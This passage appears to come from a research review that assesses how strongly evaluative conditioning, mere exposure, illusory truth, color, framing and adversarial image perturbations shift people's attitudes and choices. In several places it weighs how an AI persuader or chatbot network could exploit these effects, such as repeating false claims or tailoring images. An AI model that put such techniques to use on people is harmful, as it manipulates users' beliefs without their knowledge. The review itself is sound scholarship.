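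Olson and Fazio regard the outcome as an unqualified replication. They point out that the first four estimates do not differ significantly, so the choice of definition may not matter. Kurdi and colleagues, who all worked on the replication too, reply that this comparison is misleading because the same people appear in several rows. They instead divided the participants into three separate groups. The effect was 0.31 among the 110 who had described both pairings, 0.36 among the 333 who had noticed only part, and 0.05 among the remaining 1,007, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.13. The original definition had counted the 333 who noticed only part as unaware, and they appear to account for most of the effect.

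This is persuasive, but the questions measured awareness poorly. Nearly half the participants gave inconsistent answers, counting as aware under a strict definition but unaware under a looser one. The share who mentioned any pairing ranged from 15% at one laboratory to 74% at another. The questions also came at the end, so they tested memory of the pairings. Someone may notice a pairing, form a preference because of it, and then forget the pairing, which would look like unaware learning.

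Unaware people can also be misclassified as aware. Someone who likes a Pokémon without knowing why may reason that it must have appeared with nice things, and so answer correctly. Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2023) discuss this problem in *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*. Kurdi and colleagues accept that their strictest definition removes some unaware people, as long as enough participants remain. But if it mainly removes the people whose preferences changed, the estimate of 0.00 will be too low.

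A better experiment prevents people from noticing the pairing in the first place. In *Subliminal influence on preferences*, Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017) paired drawings of cars with pleasant or unpleasant sounds. The sound affected how much people liked a car when its drawing stayed on the screen for a full second, but not in two experiments where the drawing flashed very briefly. In the first of these, people picked the flashed car out of eight about 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing, so they were taking in some information. A third, preregistered experiment found "some indication" of an effect at 20 milliseconds.

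Stahl and colleagues gave participants two sets of buttons. For each item, participants used one set if they felt they remembered whether the things paired with it had been pleasant. If they did not, they used the other set to report their own liking for the item, and these reports showed no sign of conditioning. An older method that mixes the two kinds of answer had produced a small positive estimate.

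These results are compatible with an effect of about 0.1 on people who notice nothing, but hard to reconcile with a much larger one.

However, people can notice a pairing without noticing that it is meant to influence them. In the chocolate experiment by Wang and colleagues, 102 women looked at pictures of chocolate and fruit paired with pleasant or unpleasant images. Those who saw consistent pairings correctly identified which kind of image had gone with which food 91% of the time. Only five of the 102 worked out that the pictures were meant to change how they judged or ate the food. Evaluative conditioning therefore suits a persuader who shows the cue openly but doesn't reveal its purpose. Hiding the cue would probably remove most of the effect.

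### Mere exposure

People can also come to like something more just by seeing it repeatedly, even when it isn't paired with anything pleasant. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people rated nonsense words, invented written characters and photographs of strangers more favorably the more often they had seen them. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect.

Robert Bornstein reviewed 208 experiments on the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like things more after repeated exposure to them, in 1989. He found an average correlation of r = 0.26 between exposure and liking, equivalent to a d of about 0.54. Most of the experiments were small and none were preregistered, so the true average is probably lower. The effect was stronger when people gave their ratings after a delay, so it did not seem to disappear quickly.

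In 1992, Richard Moreland and Scott Beach tested whether seeing a person more often makes that person more attractive. Four women of similar appearance attended 0, 5, 10 or 15 lectures of a university course without talking to anyone. When students saw photographs of the women at the end of the term, they found the ones who had attended more lectures more attractive. With only four women, some of the difference could be due to the women themselves, but a classroom is a far more natural setting than a laboratory.

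R. Matthew Montoya and colleagues pooled later research in 2017 and found that liking rises with the first exposures and then falls, presumably because people get bored. Repetition is most useful for new things, because a well-known soft drink or politician has already had most of the benefit. People who dislike something from the start may dislike it more after seeing it again.

The famous evidence that exposure can increase liking without awareness comes from a 1980 experiment by William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc. They flashed irregular shapes at 24 people for a thousandth of a second each, then showed each old shape beside a new one. People picked the old shape 48% of the time when asked which they had seen before, no better than guessing, but 60% of the time when asked which they preferred. The sample was small and the result surprising, a combination that proved unreliable in behavioral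 priming. The effect of visible repetition has much broader support.

### Illusory truth

Repetition makes claims more believable too. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that plausible statements were true, in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating of statements repeated in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7, while ratings of new statements stayed about the same. The usual explanation of this illusory truth effect is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people take the ease as a sign of truth.

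Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled the research in 2010 and found effects of d = 0.39 or 0.49, depending on whether they compared repeated statements with new ones or with the same statements before repetition. The best evidence on duration comes from a preregistered 2021 experiment by Emma Henderson, Daniel Simons and Dale Barr, with 567 people in the analysis. Repeated statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones on a seven-point scale when people rated them immediately. A month later the difference was still detectable, but it had shrunk to 0.14 points, about a fifth of its original size.

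Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition made people more likely to accept false statements, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, even when they knew the right answer. In 2018 Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found that seeing a fabricated news headline just once made it seem more accurate later, even when it was labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. They found no such effect for completely absurd claims, such as that the earth is a perfect square.

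Warnings somewhat reduce people's tendency to believe statements more when they are repeated. Lena Nadarevic and André Aßfalg found in 2017 that explaining this effect to people and asking them to resist it reduced it but did not eliminate it. Madeline Jalbert, Eryn Newman and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2020 that people were less affected if they were told before reading any statements that half would be false. Nadia Brashier and colleagues found that asking people to judge whether a claim is true when they first see it could prevent the effect, but only when people knew enough to recognize the error.

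Of the four effects, this one is the most useful to someone spreading false claims. It changes beliefs directly, works with plain text, and doesn't require people to remember having seen the claim before. A chatbot network that posts the same claim in a thousand places could exploit it without arguing well. But the increase in belief is modest and mostly temporary, and the typical experiment uses trivia that participants have little reason to care about.

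### From a feeling to a choice

Most of these figures describe ratings that people give minutes after the experiment. A persuader wants to change how people buy, vote or eat, and effects on such behavior tend to be smaller.

The chocolate experiment measured several of the steps. Compared with the control group, women who had seen chocolate beside unpleasant images rated pictures of chocolate much lower relative to fruit (d = 1.28). The difference was smaller on an implicit measure, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures (d = 0.48), and smaller again when the women tasted and rated real chocolate (d = 0.41). They then ate 33.6 grams on average, compared with 37.7 in the control group. That difference is less than one 5-gram piece (d = 0.16) and could easily be due to chance.

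Cues change behavior less than they change attitudes partly because the two are imperfectly correlated. If a cue changes an attitude by d, and the attitude has a correlation of r with some behavior, the cue changes the behavior through the attitude by roughly d × r, assuming the attitude influences the behavior. In the chocolate experiment, stated attitude had a correlation of 0.18 with the amount eaten, so a very large change of 1.28 in the attitude would change the amount eaten by about 0.23. The same calculation for the implicit measure gives 0.08. How much chocolate someone eats also depends on hunger, habit and earlier meals, which the pictures didn't change.

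With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations or more in the amount eaten, so it cannot rule out a smaller effect of the pictures. Broader evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (2019), in which Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and colleagues combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Many procedures changed the implicit measures, usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations. The changes in what people said about their attitudes were smaller, and the changes in behavior were trivial. There was no evidence that changes in implicit scores led to changes in behavior.

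Implicit tests are noisy, which hides part of any real link between their scores and behavior. Many of the studies also tried only a single short session, which may be too little to change a habit. These limitations explain why a link might be hard to detect, but they don't give a persuader a reason to expect a large one. A system trained to improve people's implicit scores could become very good at that without changing their behavior.

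*Evaluative conditioning interventions* found larger effects on attitudes and behavior than on what people said they intended to do, so effects do not shrink at every step. Perhaps people think harder when they state an intention than when they take a snack from a table. It also found larger effects on implicit measures than on stated opinions, the reverse of the results in the chocolate experiment and in Hofmann and colleagues' meta-analysis. One possible reason is that people with an established opinion tend to repeat it when asked.

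As a rough illustration, suppose a campaign of pleasant pictures improves a known brand's image by 0.21 standard deviations, and the correlation between image and purchase is 0.2. Purchases would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations, or between one and two extra buyers in 100 if the choice was initially evenly split. If purchases rose by the full 0.21 standard deviations, there would be about eight extra buyers in 100. The smaller effect would still matter to a large company or in a close election, but it would rarely change an individual's choice.

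| Effect | Typical size | How long it lasts | Awareness needed | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic priming | About 31 milliseconds faster recognition | Usually seconds at most | Probably none, but hidden words work less dependably | Excellent: 126 laboratories, 19 languages |
| Evaluative conditioning | About 0.5 SD overall in older research, 0.2 when changing existing attitudes and behavior | Sometimes weeks, but weaker after a delay | Probably of the pairing, not of its purpose | Good for pairings people notice, poor for those they don't |
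| Mere exposure | About 0.5 SD, probably inflated | Persists after a delay, but too many exposures reduce it | Possibly none, on thin evidence | Many teams, mostly without preregistration |
| Illusory truth | 0.4 to 0.5 SD | Falls by about four-fifths within a month | People must read or hear the claim, but need not remember it | Good, including a large preregistered experiment |

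## How much do color and wording change what people choose?

Tests of color and wording come closer to measuring real choices than studies that find people like a made-up logo slightly more, because a website can change the shade of a link or a word in a headline for millions of visitors and count their clicks. Some of the effects are real and worth a lot of money. But they may have nothing to do with automatic associations, since a color can also make text easier to read and a word can tell people something they didn't know.

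Marketing advice about color tends to mix claims that need different evidence. Large surveys confirm that people link particular colors with particular emotions, and website tests show that color affects what people click. Much less evidence supports the claims that red makes a person look more attractive or that seeing it makes students do worse on tests.

### What colors bring to mind

In *Universal Patterns in Color-Emotion Associations*, Jonauskaite, Abu-Akel and colleagues (2020) surveyed 4,598 people from 30 nations. Participants saw 12 color words one at a time and picked any emotions they associated with each from a wheel of 20. Each nation's pattern of answers correlated closely with the pattern for the other 29, at 0.88 on average. People commonly linked black with sadness, fear and hate, yellow with joy, and red with both love and anger.

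Some associations also varied by country. Chinese participants linked white with sadness as well as relief, Greeks linked purple with sadness, and Egyptians did not link yellow with joy. A machine-learning program given only the answers identified the nation of 34% of participants, whereas always guessing the most common nation would have been right about 10% of the time. An AI persuader that knows where its readers live could take these differences into account.

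However, this was a survey of what people say colors mean, and they had plenty of time to think. Someone can know that black stands for mourning without feeling sad at the sight of a black phone. *Do we feel colours?* (Jonauskaite and Mohr, 2025) reviewed 132 articles with more than 42,000 participants, most of which showed people actual colors instead of color words. The associations were again consistent. For example, 37 of the 41 articles that matched yellow with emotion words reported a link to happiness. But only three articles involved inducing moods in participants, and the few studies of whether colors change feelings have been inconclusive. Jonauskaite and Mohr conclude that for now "we do not know if we feel colours".

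Colors are imprecise even at bringing ideas to mind. People associate happiness with eight of the 12 color categories in the review, and red can suggest romance or rage. The meaning people take from a color usually depends on the setting. Green is restful in a forest but disgusting on milk. In one experiment that Jonauskaite and Mohr describe, people temporarily liked red less after seeing pictures of red things such as blood, and more after seeing pictures of berries. An advertiser who wants red to suggest love therefore has to supply a romantic scene, and that scene would probably suggest love in any color.

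### What colors do on a web page

In a well-known color test, a Google team that could not choose between two blues for its links tested 41 shades, according to designer Doug Bowman, quoted in International Business Times' *Google testing significant change in search result by turning blue links to black*. Fortune (2016) repeats the account of Dan Cobley, then Google's UK managing director, who said the company showed each shade to 1% of users and counted the clicks. A slightly purpler blue drew more clicks than a slightly greener one. Cobley said the change was worth an extra $200 million a year in advertising revenue, a figure The Christian Science Monitor's *Google tests turning search results from blue to black* also reports.

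This is an executive's anecdote, with no click counts or margin of error. Some of 41 shades will perform well by chance, although chance matters less with groups as large as 1% of Google's users than in most experiments. The sum is also small relative to Google's total advertising revenue, which had been above $20 billion a year since 2008, so the winning blue added at most about 1%.

*Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that in 2013 Microsoft's search engine, Bing, changed three font colors so slightly that readers may struggle to see the difference. The change raised revenue by more than $10 million a year. Because the result was surprising, Microsoft repeated the test on 32 million users and found a similar effect.

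In another Bing test, with more than 10 million users, a new background color for ads cut revenue by 12%, or more than $150 million a year. Those figures imply yearly revenue of about $1.25 billion, so the better font colors raised it by roughly 0.8%.

The font colors probably worked by making the page easier to use. They brought in more money, but they also helped people complete searches more often and faster, which a pleasant association with a shade of gray or blue would be unlikely to do. An earlier Microsoft test also suggests this, since high-contrast text on its Live Search page led to 3.1% more ad clicks per user than softer colors did. Google's result is harder to explain. A purpler blue may stand out better against white, or it may look more like the links people are used to clicking. If it works by looking familiar, people have learned to associate the color with clicking, but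 the color also correctly indicates what they can click.

In the ad-background test, users who clicked on fewer ads clicked on other parts of the page instead, and the share who left without clicking anything did not change detectably. Kohavi and colleagues found the same in several other tests and concluded that shifting clicks around a page is easy, but getting more people to click at all is hard. Color influenced which links people chose, but there is no sign that it made them want something they had not come for.

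Such successes are rare. Most Bing experiments failed, and the successful ones typically improved the company's main measures by 0.1% to 1%. Perhaps one in 500 was a change that took little effort and had a large, repeatable benefit. A single statistically significant result is therefore very weak evidence of such a breakthrough. In 500 tests, about 25 ideas that do nothing will pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, while the one real breakthrough has an 80% chance of passing in a test of typical power. Kohavi and colleagues estimate that an apparent breakthrough has a 3.1% chance of being real. This is a good reason to distrust articles that recommend a button color based on one company's test. Kohavi and colleagues doubt the claim that red buttons beat green ones, partly because so few websites have adopted red buttons.

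### Does red make people attractive?

In 2008 the psychologists Andrew Elliot and Daniela Niesta reported that men found a woman more attractive if her photograph had a red background or she wore a red shirt. In one experiment, men also said they would spend more of an imaginary $100 on a date with her. The men did not seem to realize the color had influenced them. Two years later Elliot and colleagues reported that red made men more attractive to women too.

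A reliable color effect would be valuable to an AI persuader, which can recolor a photograph in a moment. But the evidence, like that for behavioral priming, came from small experiments that nearly all succeeded. The British Psychological Society's *Seeing red* quotes Gregory Francis, a psychologist at Purdue University, who argued that the researchers had either left out null results or run the experiments improperly.

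Later tests were larger, and most found little or nothing:

- *Revisiting the Red Effect on Attractiveness and Sexual Receptivity* (2016) found no effect in three studies with 830 men. One of them repeated an experiment that had found an effect, with a much larger sample.
- Wagge and Baciu (2019) pooled nine preregistered student replications in which 640 women in total rated photographs of men. Red borders changed the average rating by −0.07 points, with a confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.16.
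- *Do red objects enhance sexual attractiveness?* (2019) tested whether people look more attractive beside red products, such as laptops. Two replications, in the Netherlands and China, found no effect among 481 participants.

Robert Calin-Jageman and Gabrielle Lehmann made the most careful attempt to copy the original conditions. According to Discover, they matched the exact shades of red and consulted Elliot. Men rated women slightly higher with red (d = 0.09) and women rated men slightly lower (d = −0.09), but both differences could easily be due to chance.

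Calin-Jageman and Lehmann then worked with Elliot on *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Red on Perceived Attractiveness* (2018), an "adversarial collaboration" between researchers who disagreed about the effect. The average effect was d = 0.26 for men rating women and d = 0.13 for women rating men. Studies of women's ratings showed signs of publication bias, and the preregistered ones may have found smaller effects. Tests for bias in the studies of men's ratings were inconclusive. Both effects seemed to have shrunk over the years.

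A small effect on men remains possible. Calin-Jageman and Lehmann's confidence interval for men runs from −0.17 to 0.34, which includes the meta-analysis's average of 0.26. The results for men also vary far more than chance would explain, unlike those from independent replications of behavioral priming. Defenders of the effect can argue that it may be largest when researchers use the original shade of red. If so, the effect would be hard to use, because colors look different on different phones and many phones change them in the evening.

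*Color and Psychological Functioning* reported in 2007 that a glimpse of red impairs people's performance on intellectual tasks without their being aware of it, apparently because it makes them want to avoid failure. Several close replications did not reproduce the result.

### Gains and losses

The best-known wording effect comes from an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group read descriptions of the programs' outcomes in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

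| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Both groups had the same choice, because saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. Changing the description reversed the majority's preference.

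Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, their account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and each further gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. "Saved" sets the starting point at 600 deaths, and "die" sets it at none. Suppose that the value of x lives is x raised to the power 0.88, a figure Tversky and Kahneman later estimated from choices about money. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain option looks better. But losing 400 people for certain feels like a loss of about 195, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 like a loss of about 186, so now the gamble looks better. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this calculation leaves out.)

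The effect is dependable. In the Many Labs project, published in 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues gave versions of the problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The average effect was d = 0.60, about half the size of the original but still large. With an effect that size, if opinion is otherwise evenly divided, about 62% of people would choose the certain option with one wording and 38% with the other.

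Whether the effect involves automatic associations is less clear. Prospect theory's explanation doesn't need them, because the wording changes what people compare the outcomes with. Some researchers think the two descriptions give people different information. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when the text said that "exactly" 200 people would be saved, perhaps because many readers otherwise take "200" to mean "at least 200". Other researchers, including Valerie Reyna, have found that the effect persists when the wording rules out that reading.

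Associations are a more likely explanation for a simpler kind of framing. In 1988 Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth reported that people judged ground beef more favorably when the label said 75% lean than when it said 25% fat. Levin later argued that "lean" brings pleasant ideas to mind and "fat" unpleasant ones. But the label may also carry information, since a seller is more likely to mention leanness if the beef is leaner than usual. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson showed in 2003 that speakers do choose descriptions this way. People were more likely to call a glass half empty if it had been full before. The beef label also had less effect on people who tasted the meat.

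Framing matters much less in ordinary persuasion than in the disease problem. In 2007, Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen combined 93 studies of messages about preventing disease. Messages that described the benefits of following the advice were slightly more persuasive than those that described the disadvantages of ignoring it, but the correlation was only 0.03 (a d of about 0.06), and most of the difference seemed to come from messages about dental care. Framing may matter more in the disease problem partly because Tversky and Kahneman made their two options equally good on average, which leaves people little basis for choosing except the wording. A message about vaccination gives people facts to weigh, and they usually have opinions of their own.

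James Druckman reported in 2004 that framing effects also shrank or disappeared when people saw both descriptions, or discussed the problem with people who had seen the other one. A political advertiser usually can't stop people from seeing the other description, but a chatbot in a private conversation might be able to.

### Negative headlines

Between 2013 and 2015, the news site Upworthy routinely wrote several headlines for the same story and showed them to different visitors at random. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used the records to study whether emotional words attract readers. The records covered about 105,000 versions of stories, which visitors saw 370 million times and clicked 5.7 million times. The researchers counted the positive and negative words in each headline using a standard word list, then compared headlines for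 the same story. The journal accepted their plan before they ran the main analysis.

In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These are relative changes. Visitors clicked about 1.5% of the time, so an extra negative word added roughly 35 clicks for every 100,000 times the headline appeared.

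Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, so the differences in clicks are due to the headlines, though the negative words themselves may not have caused them. A writer who adds "disaster" to a headline often changes the rest of it as well, and may reveal more of the story or make it more mysterious. The average across many thousands of comparisons is therefore better evidence about the effect of negative headlines than about the effect of any single word.

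Unpleasant words made people more likely to open a story here, whereas evaluative conditioning would predict that such words make it less appealing. A more likely explanation is that bad news attracts attention or seems more useful to know, but that doesn't explain why words related to sadness increased clicks while words related to fear reduced them.

A click shows curiosity, but it is a poor sign of belief because people often click on things they doubt. Sharing is a poor sign too. In an experiment Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published in 2021, people were about twice as likely to say they would consider sharing false headlines that suited their politics as they were to rate those headlines accurate.

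Clicks can mislead even a company that only wants to sell something. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test in which Microsoft redesigned a page selling its Office software. The new page showed the price, and clicks per user fell by 64%, but a much larger share of the people who clicked went on to buy. A system rewarded for clicks would have hidden the price, which might have reduced sales.

### "Be a voter"

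In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that they had greatly increased voter turnout by changing a verb to a noun. Shortly before an election, registered voters answered a short survey about it. Half of them read questions such as how important it was to them "to vote", and the other half read the same questions with "to be a voter". The researchers then checked official records to see who had voted.

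Earlier research gave the idea some support. In 1999 Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman found that children thought a girl's taste for carrots was more likely to last if they heard that she was "a carrot-eater" than if they heard that she ate carrots whenever she could. Bryan and colleagues reasoned that using the noun in the survey would likewise make voting seem more a part of someone's identity, and that people would want to live up to that identity.

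Among 88 Californians in the 2008 presidential election, 96% of those who read the noun voted, compared with 82% of those who read the verb. Among 214 people in New Jersey's 2009 election for governor, the figures were 90% and 79%. Campaigns work hard to raise turnout by one or two percentage points, so a gain of 11 to 14 points from a few words in a survey would have been extraordinary.

The evidence was much weaker than those percentages suggest. The California result depends on about six people. A simple test gives p-values of about 0.04 and 0.03 for the two elections, both just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. Most of the results in the money-priming experiments were also just under it.

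Alan Gerber and colleagues ran a much larger test before primary elections in 2014 and published the results in 2016. Turnout was practically the same whether people had read the noun or the verb. It was also lower after either version of the survey than after a much shorter, ordinary message encouraging people to vote.

Bryan and colleagues objected that the new test had not recreated the right conditions, because people might care about being "a voter" in a presidential election but not in a primary that few of them were following. The objection is reasonable, since nobody expects the noun to work on people who see no value in voting. Gerber's group therefore ran another large experiment, published in 2018, in more competitive elections and again found no advantage for the noun. In 2019 Bryan and two other colleagues argued that the Gerber group's design and analysis choices had hidden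 a real effect, and that a better analysis of the group's data supported the original finding.

The noun may have a small effect in some elections. But if researchers with thousands of participants have to argue over the analysis to find it, the effect must be far smaller than 11 points, and a campaign could not rely on it.

A different message did produce an increase close to the one Bryan and colleagues had reported. Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer ran an experiment with about 180,000 households before Michigan's 2006 primary. Some received a letter that listed which of their neighbors had voted in recent elections and promised an updated list after the primary. Turnout was 37.8% among people who got the letter and 29.7% among those who got nothing. The letter worked by giving people a reason to vote, because their neighbors would find out if they didn't.

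## Can AI find images that shift what people see or pick?

A designer can test a few dozen shades of blue, but a computer can search through far more changes to a picture than any designer could think of. A digital photograph only 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, which set the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel. If a barely visible change to the picture affected what people saw or wanted, an AI persuader could add it to every picture it sent.

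### Pictures altered to fool machines

The idea comes from a weakness in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "bear" and "truck". A classifier converts the numbers in a picture into a probability for each category. Raising or lowering one number changes the probabilities slightly, and anyone who has the program can calculate which direction makes "truck" more likely. Thousands of these changes together form an adversarial perturbation. People still see a bear, perhaps with a little noise, but the classifier labels the picture a truck with high confidence. Researchers usually keep the changes small by limiting how far each number can move on its scale from 0 to 255.

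A picture altered to fool one image classifier often fools others with a different design. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such pictures also fool people. The researchers computed changes that fooled ten classifiers at once, after blurring the pictures much as the eye does away from the center of gaze. They changed each pixel value by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each of 38 people then saw pictures for about 70 milliseconds, followed by flashing black-and-white patterns, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

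In some trials people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as calling an airplane a cat or a dog after a perturbation (with a cap of 40) had altered it toward "dog". They were more likely than chance to choose the category the perturbation favored. When the right answer was available, people made more mistakes than they did with the same perturbation turned upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put that increase at 4 to 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Elsayed and colleagues noted that people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object.

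Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelet, side by side. The researchers had altered one version toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". They asked which looked more like a cat in some trials and which looked more like a truck in others. Both pictures stayed on the screen until the person answered. About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments, with caps of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

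On average, people chose the version that the classifiers favored about 53% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With a cap of 2, people in the omelet experiment chose it 52% of the time. A classifier not used to make the pictures chose the favored version 85.3% of the time. According to Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily.

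Asking two questions about the same pair is a good control, because someone who just picked the sharper picture would give the same answer to both. People's answers changed with the question. The experiments were also large, and the effect appeared for every category tested.

Earlier evidence was more mixed. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often guess how a machine would label strange images, including some that looked like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied that the agreement between people and machines was weak, and that it fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. Their criticism applies less to the omelet experiment, where the two pictures were nearly identical.

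### Why 52% is far from persuasion

A result of 52% is what you would get if the perturbation decided 4 of every 100 choices and people chose at random for the other 96. The experiment made it as easy as possible for a faint signal to matter, because the question had no right answer and people had no other basis for choosing. When people had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes, even when the perturbation's cap was 16.

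Someone choosing a phone knows the prices, has probably read some reviews, and can decide not to buy one. A signal that barely shifts a 50/50 choice will seldom outweigh these factors. Even if it kept its full strength, it would raise the number of buyers for a product that 5 in 100 people would have bought anyway to only about 5.5 in 100.

The experiments also measured only whether a picture looked like a cat, not what people wanted. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that a perturbation might make a politician look more trustworthy in a photograph, but they did not test this.

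Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, is more worried. In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he imagines an AI that generates video, sound and text for his particular brain, and says "I wouldn't stand a chance." He calls such content "manipulative superstimuli". His evidence is a bias of 2 to 3% at the smallest perturbation size, which grows with larger perturbations. This shows that people and classifiers share some sensitivities nobody had noticed, but these experiments can't show whether anything similar works on desires.

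### Larger changes to what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced much larger effects by using a "robust" classifier, one trained on perturbed pictures until small perturbations no longer fooled it easily. Changing such a classifier's answer tends to require changing features that people use too.

The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among nine kinds of animal. With the strongest perturbations, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary classifier had almost no effect.

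Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small because random noise of the same total size leaves an animal recognizable. But that total allows an average change of about 20 levels per number on the 0-to-255 scale, ten times the smallest cap in the omelet experiment. The program can also concentrate the change where it has the most effect, and so draw parts of a second animal over the first. Elsayed and colleagues had asked whether an altered picture fools people or has become a picture of something else. Here the second answer seems at least partly right, so an advertiser who wants people to see a dog could use an ordinary picture of one instead.

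The technique can also help people learn. *L-WISE* (2024) used a robust classifier to select and enhance pictures for people learning to recognize unfamiliar categories, and these learners then did better on unaltered pictures.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tried to exploit differences between people. They generated handwritten digits that could pass for either of two numbers, such as 3 and 7, and collected 116,715 judgments from 246 people, after excluding 154 others who failed checks. In a second experiment, 18 people each judged about 500 digits, and the researchers adjusted a classifier to imitate each person. They used these classifiers to generate new digits meant to make one person in a pair see a 3, for example, and the other a 7.

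The tailored digits split pairs of people between the two intended numbers about 3 percentage points more often than the earlier digits had. When a pair did split, each person saw the number intended for them, rather than the other person's, about 12 points more often. So the classifiers had learned something about individuals, but only after hundreds of answers from each person, and only for digits that were already ambiguous.

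A persuader who cannot test every picture on people has to rely on a model of how they see, and even robust classifiers are imperfect models. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers disagreed, with one favoring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". The 60 people who viewed these images mostly agreed with one another. The other participants' majority answer predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, while each of the four classifiers predicted it correctly between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

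Those four scores average 50% by design, because when two classifiers disagree about a two-way choice, exactly one of them matches the person. A fairer figure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. A program that searches for the images a classifier scores highest is likely to find ones that the classifier gets wrong.

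### Feelings and brain responses

The same kind of search can target a feeling instead of a category. *GANalyze* (2019) used one program to alter images so that a second would predict higher pleasantness. The changes often included stronger colors, blurrier backgrounds and bluer skies.

People don't always respond as the program predicts. In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) tried to make pictures less stirring so that people would spend less time online. They trained a program on about 20,000 pictures that people had rated for pleasantness and emotional intensity. Two of their editing methods changed only color, contrast and style. A third changed the content, for example by making people look older or adding clothes. The program predicted that the color and style edits would do more to make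 the pictures feel calm and neutral. But when 56 people rated the results, only the content edits had that effect. They raised pleasantness from slightly negative to neutral, a change of 1.51 standard deviations.

Gebhardt and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment in which 182 people browsed a social media feed. Although the content edits greatly changed how people rated individual pictures, people who saw the edited pictures reported about the same feelings as people who saw the originals, and their overall browsing time did not detectably differ. An unplanned analysis found that, among those who left the feed before time ran out, people with edited pictures left sooner. That is weak evidence, because the edits may also have affected who left. The experiment could also have missed a small effect on emotion, because it relied on a single rating after browsing, which is a crude measure.

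*MindPilot* (2026) used each person's own ratings to guide the search for pleasant images. Over ten rounds, the average pleasantness rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Finding pictures that someone rates as pleasant is useful to an advertiser, but people can also do this without AI, for example by looking through a photo album.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) drove chosen groups of neurons in monkeys well beyond their normal range by making nearly invisible changes to pictures. They recorded from electrodes in each animal's brain, built a model of those neurons overnight, and computed a separate change for every picture. A persuader who reaches strangers through their phones could not make such recordings. The experiment also measured only neural activity,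 not what the monkeys chose.

Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, came closer to testing for a superstimulus. They used AI to generate images that would strongly activate the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. The search started from pictures expected to have little effect on the amygdala and mostly ended with highly expressive human faces, many of them smiling. In a small test, six new participants viewed the images in a brain scanner. Their amygdalas responded more strongly to the generated images than to ordinary pictures chosen for having little effect, but no more strongly than to the best photographs in an existing collection. The researchers suggest that using a model of each person's own brain might work better.

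### Editing pictures to win a choice

In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) allowed noticeable changes to images. They mainly studied what sways AI agents that shop or book hotels for people, but they also tested 154 human participants. They started with 100 pictures each of hotels, houses, products and computer-generated job applicants.

The process begins when an image editor receives a simple instruction to make the hotel or product more appealing. After that, their main method runs as a contest between two edited versions:

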